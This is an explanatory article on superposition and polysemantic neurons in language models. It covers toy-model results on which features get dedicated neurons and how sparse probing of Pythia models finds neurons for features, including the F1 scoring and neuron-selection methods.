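# Sparse probing of individual neurons as a test of where superposition occurs

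## What are neurons, features and superposition?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has neurons or dimensions. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a trained network's weights and internal values to work out what it computes. The easiest way to do this would be to find out what each neuron stands for, but this often fails in language models because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition could explain why, since a network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features.

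Experiments on very small networks suggest that important features tend to get their own neurons, while rare features share them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in real language models. They used sparse probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a property of the text from only a few neurons.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

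A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, "Harvard" is one token when it follows a space but is otherwise split into "Har" and "vard".

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. At first the stream encodes only the token's identity, and each later layer reads it and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately and contain about two thirds of the parameters in the models discussed here.

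An MLP layer is a large set of neurons side by side. Each neuron has a vector of input weights *w*, with one number for every dimension of the residual stream, a single number *b*, the bias, and a vector of output weights *v*. If *x* is the residual stream at some position, after a normalization step that rescales it, the activation of the neuron is

a = σ(w · x + b)

and the neuron adds *a* times *v* to the stream. The function σ is the activation function. The simplest one in common use, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers alone; GELU, which the models of Gurnee and colleagues use, is a smoothed version of it. The input weights thus fix which pattern in the stream excites the neuron, the bias fixes how strong the pattern must be, and the output weights fix what later layers receive.

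A neuron of this kind can compute a logical AND. Suppose the stream at the token "Tower" contains two quantities. One equals 1 if the current token is "Tower". The other equals 1 if the previous token was "Eiffel", using information that an attention layer has brought over. A neuron with input weights of 1 on both and a bias of −1 computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 when both tokens are present and 0 when either is missing. Its output weights might then add a direction that represents Paris. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as one possible account of what MLP layers do. They suggest that neurons also combine many small pieces of evidence into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a text is Python code.

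The models in the study belong to the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, has a residual stream of 512 dimensions and six layers of 2,048 neurons, 12,288 in all. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 524,288 neurons across 32 layers.

Some authors call any number inside a network a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues use the word only for a unit of an MLP layer, and they read its value just after the activation function. They read it there because only a linear map separates neuron values at that point from the residual stream, so later layers can directly use a weighted sum of several neurons.

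### Why the neuron axes are special

Asking what a single number represents makes sense only if that number differs in some way from an arbitrary mixture of numbers. In theory, the numbers in the residual stream do not. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, and a matrix can undo any rotation. If we rotate the whole stream and adjust all the matrices to match, the network gives the same outputs even though the content of every coordinate has changed. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained transformer in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, after changing its normalization so that rotation would not affect it. The model's predictions got slightly worse, by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting weights.

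In the MLP layer, rotating the axes of the neurons changes what the network computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis.

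A privileged basis also encourages features to align with neurons during training, because each neuron has its own threshold and two features that pass through the same neuron interfere with each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this incentive does not guarantee alignment. Features may still be spread across several neurons, but it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron means.

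In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take on extreme values, which should not happen if all directions were alike. In the 200-million-parameter model of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out normalization and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation, reporting that a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead showed no special coordinates. The extreme values are then a by-product of training and give no reason to read meanings off single coordinates of the stream, whereas the architecture of the MLP layer does give a reason to do so there.

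### Features and the ways neurons can carry them

There is no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognize. Elhage and colleagues object that a network might discover something useful for which people have no concept, and they lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, which is awkward for a study of which features get neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of a representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. For work on single neurons, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", though researchers can only test for properties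 they have thought of and labelled.

Most of this research also assumes that features are directions. Each feature that is present contributes a fixed pattern of activations, scaled by its strength, and these patterns add up.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons plausibly responds to one feature, cutlery, while a neuron that fires for dice and for poetry responds to two. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the line between these cases is subjective for now. A monosemantic neuron that signals its feature by itself is a dedicated neuron. A feature has a distributed representation when a combination of neurons represents it, whether that is two neurons or most of the layer.

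A layer of two neurons can illustrate all these notions. The table lists both neurons' activations when each feature is present alone, under four invented codes.

| Code | French text | Legal text | Go code | Polysemantic neurons? | Distributed features? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | absent | no | no | no |
| Doubled | (1, 1) | absent | absent | no | yes | no |
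| Mixed | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | absent | yes | yes | no |
| Crowded | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | yes | yes, for Go code | yes |

Under the doubled code both neurons fire for French and for nothing else. The feature is distributed, yet each neuron is monosemantic.

The mixed code has polysemantic neurons and distributed features but no superposition. It is the code most likely to mislead, because each neuron on its own responds to both French and legal text. But there are as many neurons as features, and the strength of each feature can be recovered exactly. If *p* and *q* are the two activations, the strength of French is (2p − q)/3 and the strength of legal text is (2q − p)/3. For example, a French legal document produces activations of (3, 3), and the formulas give 1 for both features.

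The crowded code has three features in two neurons. No weighted sum can separate them in all cases, but ReLU can if only one is present: ReLU(p − q) detects French, ReLU(q − p) detects legal text and ReLU(p + q − 1) detects code in the Go programming language. A French legal document produces (1, 1), the same pattern as Go code, so the formulas wrongly detect Go code and miss both French and legal text. Errors from overlapping features are called interference. If the three features were French, German and Go code, and never more than one occurred at a time, the crowded code would work without error. In one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training produced this same binary code for three features in two neurons.

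Superposition does not require distributed features either. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they represent 200 features, each on a single neuron. The network could still tell each neuron's two features apart, since the residual stream may already contain the information that the text is a novel.

### Why superposition needs a count

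We can show that a neuron is polysemantic by examining that neuron alone, and that a feature is distributed by examining that feature alone. Superposition is a property of a whole layer or stream, and proving it requires showing that the features outnumber the neurons or dimensions. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, the neurons must on average take part in more than one feature. The reverse does not hold, because polysemantic neurons may also come from features that lie at an angle to the neuron axes, as in the mixed code. Bereska and Gavves list redundancy as another possible source, since noise during training may push a network to spread a feature over several neurons.

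Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so their number can only be estimated from what seems plausible. Gurnee and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons but probably has information on more than 5 million people, as well as places, phrases and everything else. This is a good argument that features outnumber neurons overall, but it cannot establish which features share neurons, or that any particular neuron is polysemantic because there are too few neurons for the features.

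Features made of other features can be mistaken for features in superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates composition from superposition with an example from neuroscience, in which a network has to represent objects of four shapes and four colours, or sixteen combinations. It could have sixteen neurons, one for each combination. It could have eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, so that a red triangle activates the "red" neuron and the "triangle" neuron. Or it could have four neurons and use their sixteen on-off patterns as a binary code. The eight-neuron network represents a red triangle with two neurons, but this is composition, because the features are colours and shapes and each has its own neuron. Only the four-neuron network uses superposition, which lets it use fewer neurons but prevents it from representing two objects at once. Needing several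 neurons to recognize something is therefore compatible with either composition or superposition.

### Storing features and computing them

Superposition in the residual stream and superposition among neurons are different phenomena, and most of the theory is about the stream. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind representational superposition. Some layer has already computed the features, and the network only has to store them in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, so that a later layer can recover them. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The interference between two stored features depends on the angle between their directions and is small when they are nearly perpendicular.

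Computational superposition is the use of neurons to compute more features than there are neurons. The AND neuron for "Eiffel Tower" shows why this is harder. One neuron can detect one pair of words, but the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons in a layer, far fewer than the word pairs that matter for predicting text. To detect them all, each neuron has to help detect many pairs, and its activation function acts on the sum of its inputs. Interference between two features then depends on more than the angle between their directions, and Gurnee and colleagues write that this additional interference is not well understood.

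Single MLP neurons are relevant to computational superposition because the network computes in them. The toy networks behind the predictions mostly stored and retrieved features. Elhage and colleagues also trained some to compute absolute values, which requires the activation function, and found that these networks could also handle more features than a one-to-one assignment of neurons to features would allow. But computing an absolute value is very different from recognizing a phrase or a language, and a prediction carried over from storage to computation may fail in a language model even if the toy result is correct.

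Real models have very different kinds of features. "This token completes the phrase 'social security'" is true of a tiny fraction of tokens and depends on two adjacent words. "This text is French" is true of thousands of tokens in a row and depends on evidence from throughout the text. Sparse probing can test which features like these have their own neuron, which share neurons, and in which layers the sharing occurs.

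## Which features did toy models predict would get their own neurons?

Toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data, led researchers to expect that important features get their own neurons while rare ones share neurons. In these models, researchers choose the features and set how often each one occurs and how much it matters, which they can't do with ordinary text.

### A network with known features

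Elhage and colleagues replaced text with lists of random numbers in which each number represents one feature. A feature is absent (value 0) with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. S is the feature's sparsity, and p = 1 − S is its frequency. In most experiments, the features occurred independently and all had the same frequency.

The basic network compresses a list x of n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

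h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stands for one feature in the compressed space. If the column is zero, the network ignores the feature. If it is at right angles to all the other columns, the feature has a dimension of its own. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over many lists:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenters choose the importance Iᵢ of each feature. It multiplies the feature's error on every list, so it is an importance per occurrence. Representing a feature reduces the network's average loss by an amount that also depends on how often the feature occurs.

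A toy network with two dimensions and five features of different importance represented more of the features as they became sparser. When all five features were always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

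To find the boundaries between such outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and only one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1, the importance of the second ranged from 0.1 to 10, and the frequency of both ranged from 1 to 0.01. The three natural solutions are to use the dimension for only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), for only the second (W = [0, 1]), or for both in superposition, pointing in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). A plot of the outcomes against frequency and importance resembles a phase diagram in physics, because the best solution changes abruptly at the boundaries.

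Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also found a fourth solution, in which both features point in the same direction, so the network cannot distinguish them. This solution appears when both features are frequent and important.

### Why rarity makes sharing cheap

Suppose two independent features share a dimension and each occurs with frequency p. At p = 0.1, exactly one is present 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and both are present 1% of the time, a ratio of 18. At p = 0.01, the figures are 1.98% and 0.01%, a ratio of 198.

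Alternating interference occurs when only one of two features is present, but the network wrongly detects some of the other. It falls roughly in proportion to p, the probability that a feature is present. The benefit of representing a feature also falls in proportion to p, so rarity alone does not make this interference more worth accepting. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present and their patterns combine into one that represents neither. It falls with p², much faster than the benefit.

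To benefit from superposition, the network therefore needs another way to remove alternating interference. If two features have weights of 1 and −1 and only the first is present, a linear network outputs −1 for the second when it should output 0. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are. Adding a ReLU turns the −1 into the correct value of 0. Only simultaneous interference remains. If both features are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the network outputs 0 for both.

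A simplified version of the network, with no bias and with features that are always either 0 or 1, shows where the boundaries of the phase diagram come from. Ignoring the second feature costs pI₂ on average, and ignoring the first costs pI₁. Sharing costs p²(I₁ + I₂), because it causes errors only when both features are present. Sharing is then the cheapest solution when

p/(1 − p) < I₂/I₁ < (1 − p)/p

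At p = 0.5, no ratio satisfies this condition, so the more important feature gets the dimension to itself. At p = 0.1, the two features share the dimension if neither is more than nine times as important as the other. At p = 0.01, the limit is 99 times.

If the two features differ in frequency, the loss from sharing a neuron is p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂), and the rarer feature is disturbed in a larger share of its occurrences. The chance that a given occurrence of one feature is disturbed equals the frequency of the other. A rare phrase that shared a neuron with a feature present on 10% of tokens would be disturbed in 10% of its occurrences, while the frequent feature would rarely be disturbed. This is a reason to keep frequent features apart from the rest, but networks whose features are all equally frequent cannot demonstrate it.

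Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of a single feature in one experiment. They started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each at p = 0.05. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, leaving it more room. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

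Features that never occur together cause no simultaneous interference, however often each one occurs. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sets of features where only one could be present at a time, and in the trained networks these features pointed in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together were at right angles when there was room. In one network with ten dimensions and two such sets of ten features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, and the overlaps were between the sets.

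### Why n-grams suit superposition

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, such as the bigram "social security". Gurnee and colleagues point out that, for any fixed n, exactly one n-gram can end at the current token. All bigrams are therefore mutually exclusive, although there are as many possible bigrams as pairs of tokens in the vocabulary.

An n-gram is also binary, either present or absent, which makes alternating interference easier to remove. In the pentagon, each feature's direction overlaps with those of its two neighbours by about 0.31, so when one feature is fully present, the network receives a signal of 1 for that feature and 0.31 for each neighbour. If features are binary, the network can subtract 0.31 from every signal and multiply the result by 1.45. The feature that is present then comes out as 1 and all the others as 0.

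The same correction distorts features that vary in strength. A feature with a strength of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and one with a strength below 0.31 comes out as 0, because a weak feature looks the same as interference from a strong neighbour. Avoiding these errors requires keeping the directions further apart, so fewer of these features than binary ones fit into the same space.

Any number of binary features can in principle fit into two dimensions if no two occur together. For example, 100 features could be spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbours would overlap by 0.998, so to isolate one feature the network would have to subtract 0.998 and multiply by about 500. Real networks have limited precision, and such a code needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, which researchers can look for in trained models.

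The argument has limits in real text. Bigrams exclude one another but not longer n-grams, so "social security" often occurs with "the social security". Bigrams also occur with other kinds of features, such as the language or subject of the text. If a neuron responds to both a bigram and French text, the two can still interfere, even though bigrams exclude one another.

### From dimensions to neurons

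The compressed layer in the basic network has no activation function, so a feature with its own dimension there can lie at any angle to the axes. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to this layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx).

They first gave such a network ten features and five neurons, with importance 0.75ⁱ for feature i. They trained 1,000 copies at each frequency and kept the one with the lowest loss. At frequencies above about 0.5, all five neurons were monosemantic. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the other two. At 0.15 only two neurons were monosemantic, at 0.12 only one, and below about 0.08 none.

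This network has a serious weakness as a model of an MLP layer, because its task does not require the hidden ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

Their second experiment is the closest they came to real neurons, because the network could not do without the activation function. It had to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each feature was zero or had a random value between −1 and 1, and feature i had importance 0.8ⁱ. The network was

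h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

with the target yᵢ = |xᵢ|. One neuron can compute ReLU(x) and another ReLU(−x), and the sum of the two is |x|. Forty neurons can therefore handle twenty features exactly, two for each feature. Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of all features together and judged by eye, from plots of the weights, how polysemantic each neuron was.

| Frequency of each feature | Features present on average | Neurons after training |
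|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | all monosemantic |
| 0.3 | 30 | still monosemantic |
| 0.1 | 10 | a few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | a few highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 | 1 | more polysemantic neurons beside many monosemantic ones |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | polysemantic neurons with still more features each |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | all highly polysemantic |

In the mixed networks, the monosemantic neurons tended to represent the most important features. Frequency cannot explain which features got their own neurons, because all features in a network had the same frequency, but it did determine how many neurons remained monosemantic.

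The choice of importances probably delayed sharing until features were rarer. With a factor of 0.8, the first twenty features account for almost 99% of the total importance, so representing the other eighty would have helped the network little. If a language model has a longer tail of moderately useful features, sharing could begin at higher frequencies than in the table. The thresholds therefore should not be applied to text, though the order in which features start to share neurons may still hold.

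Many of the polysemantic neurons had one feature with a large weight and several with small weights. Such a neuron would seem monosemantic to anyone who looked only at its strongest activations.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how one of these networks shared a neuron between two features. Suppose the neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output in this case, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. The interference falls mostly on B, where the network can remove it.

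### Capacity and marginal benefit

A month after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained the three outcomes as the division of a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature takes up. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, ½ for each member of an opposite pair, ⅖ for each feature in the pentagon and 0 for an ignored feature. The capacities of all features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

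The marginal benefit of capacity is how much the loss falls when a feature gets slightly more capacity. If two features each have a fraction of a dimension and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving some capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. In the best allocation, all features with fractional capacity must therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this level once it has the full dimension, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this level from the start.

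Sharing also requires diminishing returns: each additional unit of capacity must help a feature less than the one before. If returns increase instead, giving one feature a whole dimension is always better than dividing that dimension among several. In the toy models of Scherlis and colleagues, returns diminish for rare features and increase for frequent ones.

They solved one case exactly, in which the network's activation function squares its input. The task is to compute the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. All features have the same distribution, with a variance of 1, so the rarer they are, the larger their values when they occur. Rarity affects the solution through the kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from a few large values. If a feature is present with probability p and uniformly distributed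 around zero when present, k = 9/(5p).

A feature then gets a full dimension if its importance is above a threshold t, which depends on the other features and on the number of neurons. It gets nothing if its importance is below 2t/(k − 1), and a fraction in between. If k is 3 or less, which for these features means a frequency of at least 0.6, no feature gets a fraction. For six features and three neurons, where five features have importance 1, the formulas give these limits for the sixth:

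| Frequency of each feature | Ignored if importance is below | Full dimension if importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 2.5 |

As features become rarer, the importance a feature needs to be represented at all falls steeply, while the importance it needs to get a full dimension barely rises and never exceeds 2.5. An important enough feature therefore gets a full dimension in this model, however rare all the features are. More important features also share dimensions less in the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, but importance doesn't guarantee them a full dimension there. When Scherlis and colleagues ran that network with six features in three dimensions, a feature could be in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

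A feature can also have a full dimension to itself without having its own neuron. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change capacity or the quadratic network's output, so features in that network have no reason to align with individual neurons. Scherlis and colleagues obtained similar phase diagrams for their task with ReLU and GELU, but they again measured capacity, which doesn't show whether features align with neurons. The evidence that important features do align comes from Elhage and colleagues' experiments with a hidden ReLU layer.

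The models also differ in how features share dimensions. In the compression network, features often form small separate groups, such as opposite pairs, and one neuron could represent such a pair. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and each is spread over many neurons. The toy models therefore leave open whether a shared feature in a language model should involve two neurons or hundreds.

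### Four predictions for language models

The toy models lead to four predictions that researchers can test on a language model's neurons.

1. **Important features get their own neurons.** Elhage and colleagues observed this in the absolute-value networks in 2022, and Scherlis and colleagues derived the corresponding rule for dimensions the same year. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to context features such as "this text is French", which they thought important enough to justify a whole neuron.
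2. **Rare features share neurons.** Elhage and colleagues stated this in 2022. They used it to explain why neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers are so polysemantic, suggesting that these neurons tell apart rare cases such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. This explained an observation that they had already made, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.
3. **Mutually exclusive features share neurons, especially if they are binary.** Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that networks short of space put such features in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues extended the idea to n-grams in 2023.
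4. **More neurons mean more dedicated neurons.** Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that any given feature should eventually get its own neuron in a large enough network, provided that features differ in importance. They also expected that very large networks could still have a large share of their features in superposition, since a larger network may represent more features as well.

The formulas of Scherlis and colleagues support the fourth prediction if the number of features stays the same. When six features share three dimensions, one of them is sure to get a full dimension if it is 2.5 times as important as the others. When they share five dimensions, 1.25 times is enough.

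The predictions can conflict. French text and German text are both important features, which suggests that each should get its own neuron. But a text is rarely in both languages, which suggests that they could share one. Gurnee and colleagues expected importance to matter more, partly because context features may not be strictly binary or exclusive. A context feature also occurs alongside many other features over the length of a text, so sharing a neuron with any of them would often cause interference.

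Recent theory complicates the third prediction. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features might share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions to save space, since they almost never come up together. The days of the week might share dimensions because the network needs to represent their order, which their positions in the shared space encode. Mutually exclusive features that share neurons may therefore do so because they are related, even if the network has room to separate them. Shared neurons are stronger evidence of superposition when the features are unrelated.

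Ivanov and colleagues also prove that when a toy model uses all its capacity, its features fall into groups that occupy separate subspaces, and features in different groups do not interfere with each other. These subspaces can lie at any angle to the neuron axes, so the result does not change the predictions about which features get their own neurons.

### Frequency and importance in text

The toy models have separate settings for frequency and importance, but summaries of the results often merge the two. Gurnee and colleagues say that the most prevalent and important features get dedicated neurons, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that the most important or frequent ones do. The two are hard to separate in text because the average amount by which a feature reduces the loss is its frequency multiplied by the reduction per occurrence.

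Suppose 1% of tokens are in French texts and recognizing French lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of them. The average loss over all text then falls by 0.001. Suppose also that "social security" occurs once in 100,000 tokens and recognizing it lowers the loss by 3 each time. This lowers the average loss by 0.00003. The phrase is therefore thirty times as important as French per occurrence, but about thirty times less important when averaged over all text.

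A feature's average importance should matter more than its importance per occurrence in determining whether it gets its own neuron, since training minimizes the average loss. In the simplified network with two features and one dimension, ignoring a feature adds its frequency times its importance per occurrence to the loss. If the network can represent only one of the two, it minimizes the loss by keeping the one with the larger product. High frequency favours a dedicated neuron both by raising a feature's average importance and by making the feature less suited to sharing a neuron with others.

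The toy experiments do not separate these effects. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon rarer, they left its importance per occurrence at 1, so its average importance fell too. Scherlis and colleagues avoided this by holding the variance of every feature constant, but they also gave all features the same frequency. To isolate the effect of rarity within one network, an experiment would have to make some features rarer than others and raise the rarer features' importance per occurrence to compensate.

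The same difficulty affects tests on language models. A context feature such as French is more frequent than a compound word such as "social security" and very likely more important on average. If French has a dedicated neuron and "social security" does not, the first two predictions are both correct, but we can't tell whether frequency or importance made the difference. The third prediction could also explain the result, because bigrams are mutually exclusive and binary. To separate these explanations, researchers would need features that differ in only one of these respects, such as two bigrams that are equally rare but reduce the loss by very different amounts.

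## How does sparse probing find neurons, and what can its scores show?

To test these predictions on a language model, researchers first have to find the neurons that respond to a given feature. Even the smallest Pythia model has thousands of neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues automated the search with sparse probing, in which they trained classifiers called probes.

### From labelled text to a probe

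The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect examples of text and label each one by whether the feature is present.
2. Run the language model on the text and record the activations of the neurons in one MLP layer.
3. Choose at most k neurons.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations of those neurons.
5. Score the classifier on examples that played no part in the fitting.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this for every layer, with several values of k. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the feature is present as

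P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + β₁a₁ + … + βₖaₖ)))

Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and fitting sets the weights β and the constant c. This classifier is called a k-sparse probe. If k = 1, the probe applies a threshold to one neuron, for example predicting "French" whenever the neuron's activation is above a certain value. A probe with so few weights has limited capacity to memorize examples or compute the feature itself, so a good score probably reflects something the model has already computed.

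The study covers over 100 features in ten collections and seven Pythia models.

| Collection | Example of a feature | Share of positive examples | What the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | French | 11% | average over a text |
| Programming language | Go | 11% | average over a file, without its first 50 tokens |
| Source of the text | US patents | 11% | average over a text |
| Part of speech | verb | 20% | one token |
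| Grammatical role | subject | 20% | one token |
| Word form | past tense | 20% | one token |
| Spelling | all capitals | 26% | one token |
| Compound words | "social security" | 20% | last token of the phrase |
| LaTeX, a typesetting language | denominator of a fraction | 26% | one token |
| Facts about people | politician | 17–50% | tokens of the surname |

Averaging a neuron's activations over a text makes the result less specific. A neuron that fires only on French nouns also has a higher average activation in French texts than in other texts, so researchers can mistake it for a neuron that detects French in general unless they check its activations on individual tokens.

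The choice of negative examples also affects which neurons a probe finds. Suppose a dataset for the feature "politician" contains only the names of politicians and of other people. A neuron that responds to everything political would then score as well as one that responds only to politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, few are names, so a neuron that responds to people in general would score well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore often used negative examples that resemble the positive ones. For verb tenses, they compared verbs only with other verbs. For denominators, half of the negative examples were numerators and half were random tokens.

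Their dataset of athletes shows how a probe can still mislead. It contained only names of athletes from five sports, and the probes found neurons that seemed to detect each sport's players. On other text, most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the supposed neuron for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure when most examples are negative. If 80% are negative, a classifier that always predicts "absent" is 80% accurate. Gurnee and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe detects. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the formulas are

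precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical test set of 2,000 positive and 8,000 negative examples, the same proportions as in the study's compound-word data, a neuron fires on 1,900 of the positives and 300 of the negatives. Its precision is 1,900/2,200, or 0.86, its recall is 0.95, and its F1 is about 0.90. A classifier that always predicts "present" would have an F1 of 0.33, but 0.67 if half of the examples were positive. F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable between collections with different shares of positives.

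Precision can be far lower in ordinary text, where most features are much rarer than in a probing dataset. Suppose a better neuron also detects 95% of the positives but fires on only 0.1% of the negatives. On the test set it produces 8 false positives, and its F1 is 0.97. If the feature occurs once per 100,000 tokens in ordinary text, 100 million tokens contain 1,000 occurrences, and the neuron detects 950 of them. If it still fires on 0.1% of all other tokens, it produces about 100,000 false positives. Its precision is just under 1%, and its F1 is about 0.02. A high score on a probing dataset therefore does not show that a neuron is dedicated to the feature, since over 99% of its activations in ordinary text may have other causes.

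Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron probably represents titles in general. Low precision can therefore mean either that a neuron is polysemantic or that it represents a broader feature than the one the researchers labelled.

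Low recall with high precision suggests that a neuron represents a narrower feature than the one probed for. In the largest model, one neuron the probes found for verbs fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Another neuron had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, because it fired on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that describe nouns.

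Both measures also depend on how researchers fit the probe. Gurnee and colleagues weighted the examples so that the positive and negative classes counted equally. With 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives, a missed positive then counts four times as much as a false positive, which favours recall over precision.

### Choosing the neurons

A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which can form about 730 billion sets of three. No known algorithm can always find the best set quickly, so researchers mostly rely on approximations.

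The simplest method scores each neuron by its mean difference, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones, and keeps the k neurons with the highest scores. The F-statistic also accounts for how much the activations vary within each class, so a neuron with erratic activations scores lower. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can also identify neurons for which no single threshold separates the classes, such as one with medium activations on French text and either low or high activations on everything else.

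These three methods score every neuron separately, so they may select two neurons that carry the same information. L1 regularization instead fits one probe to all the neurons, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes many weights to zero, and ranks the neurons by the size of their weights. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats the process on the neurons it kept. Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from 256 neurons down to one.

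"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" also uses optimal sparse probing, which searches for the best set of k neurons for a linear classifier. The algorithm keeps a lower bound on the loss that any set of k neurons could achieve and raises it step by step. Once the bound reaches the loss of the best set found so far, no other set of that size can do better on the training examples.

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference. For optimal sparse probing, they kept only 50 neurons and stopped the search after 60 seconds. They then fitted a new logistic regression to the neurons each method chose. The table lists F1 scores from the best layer in each case, averaged over all models and features.

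| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 regularization | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
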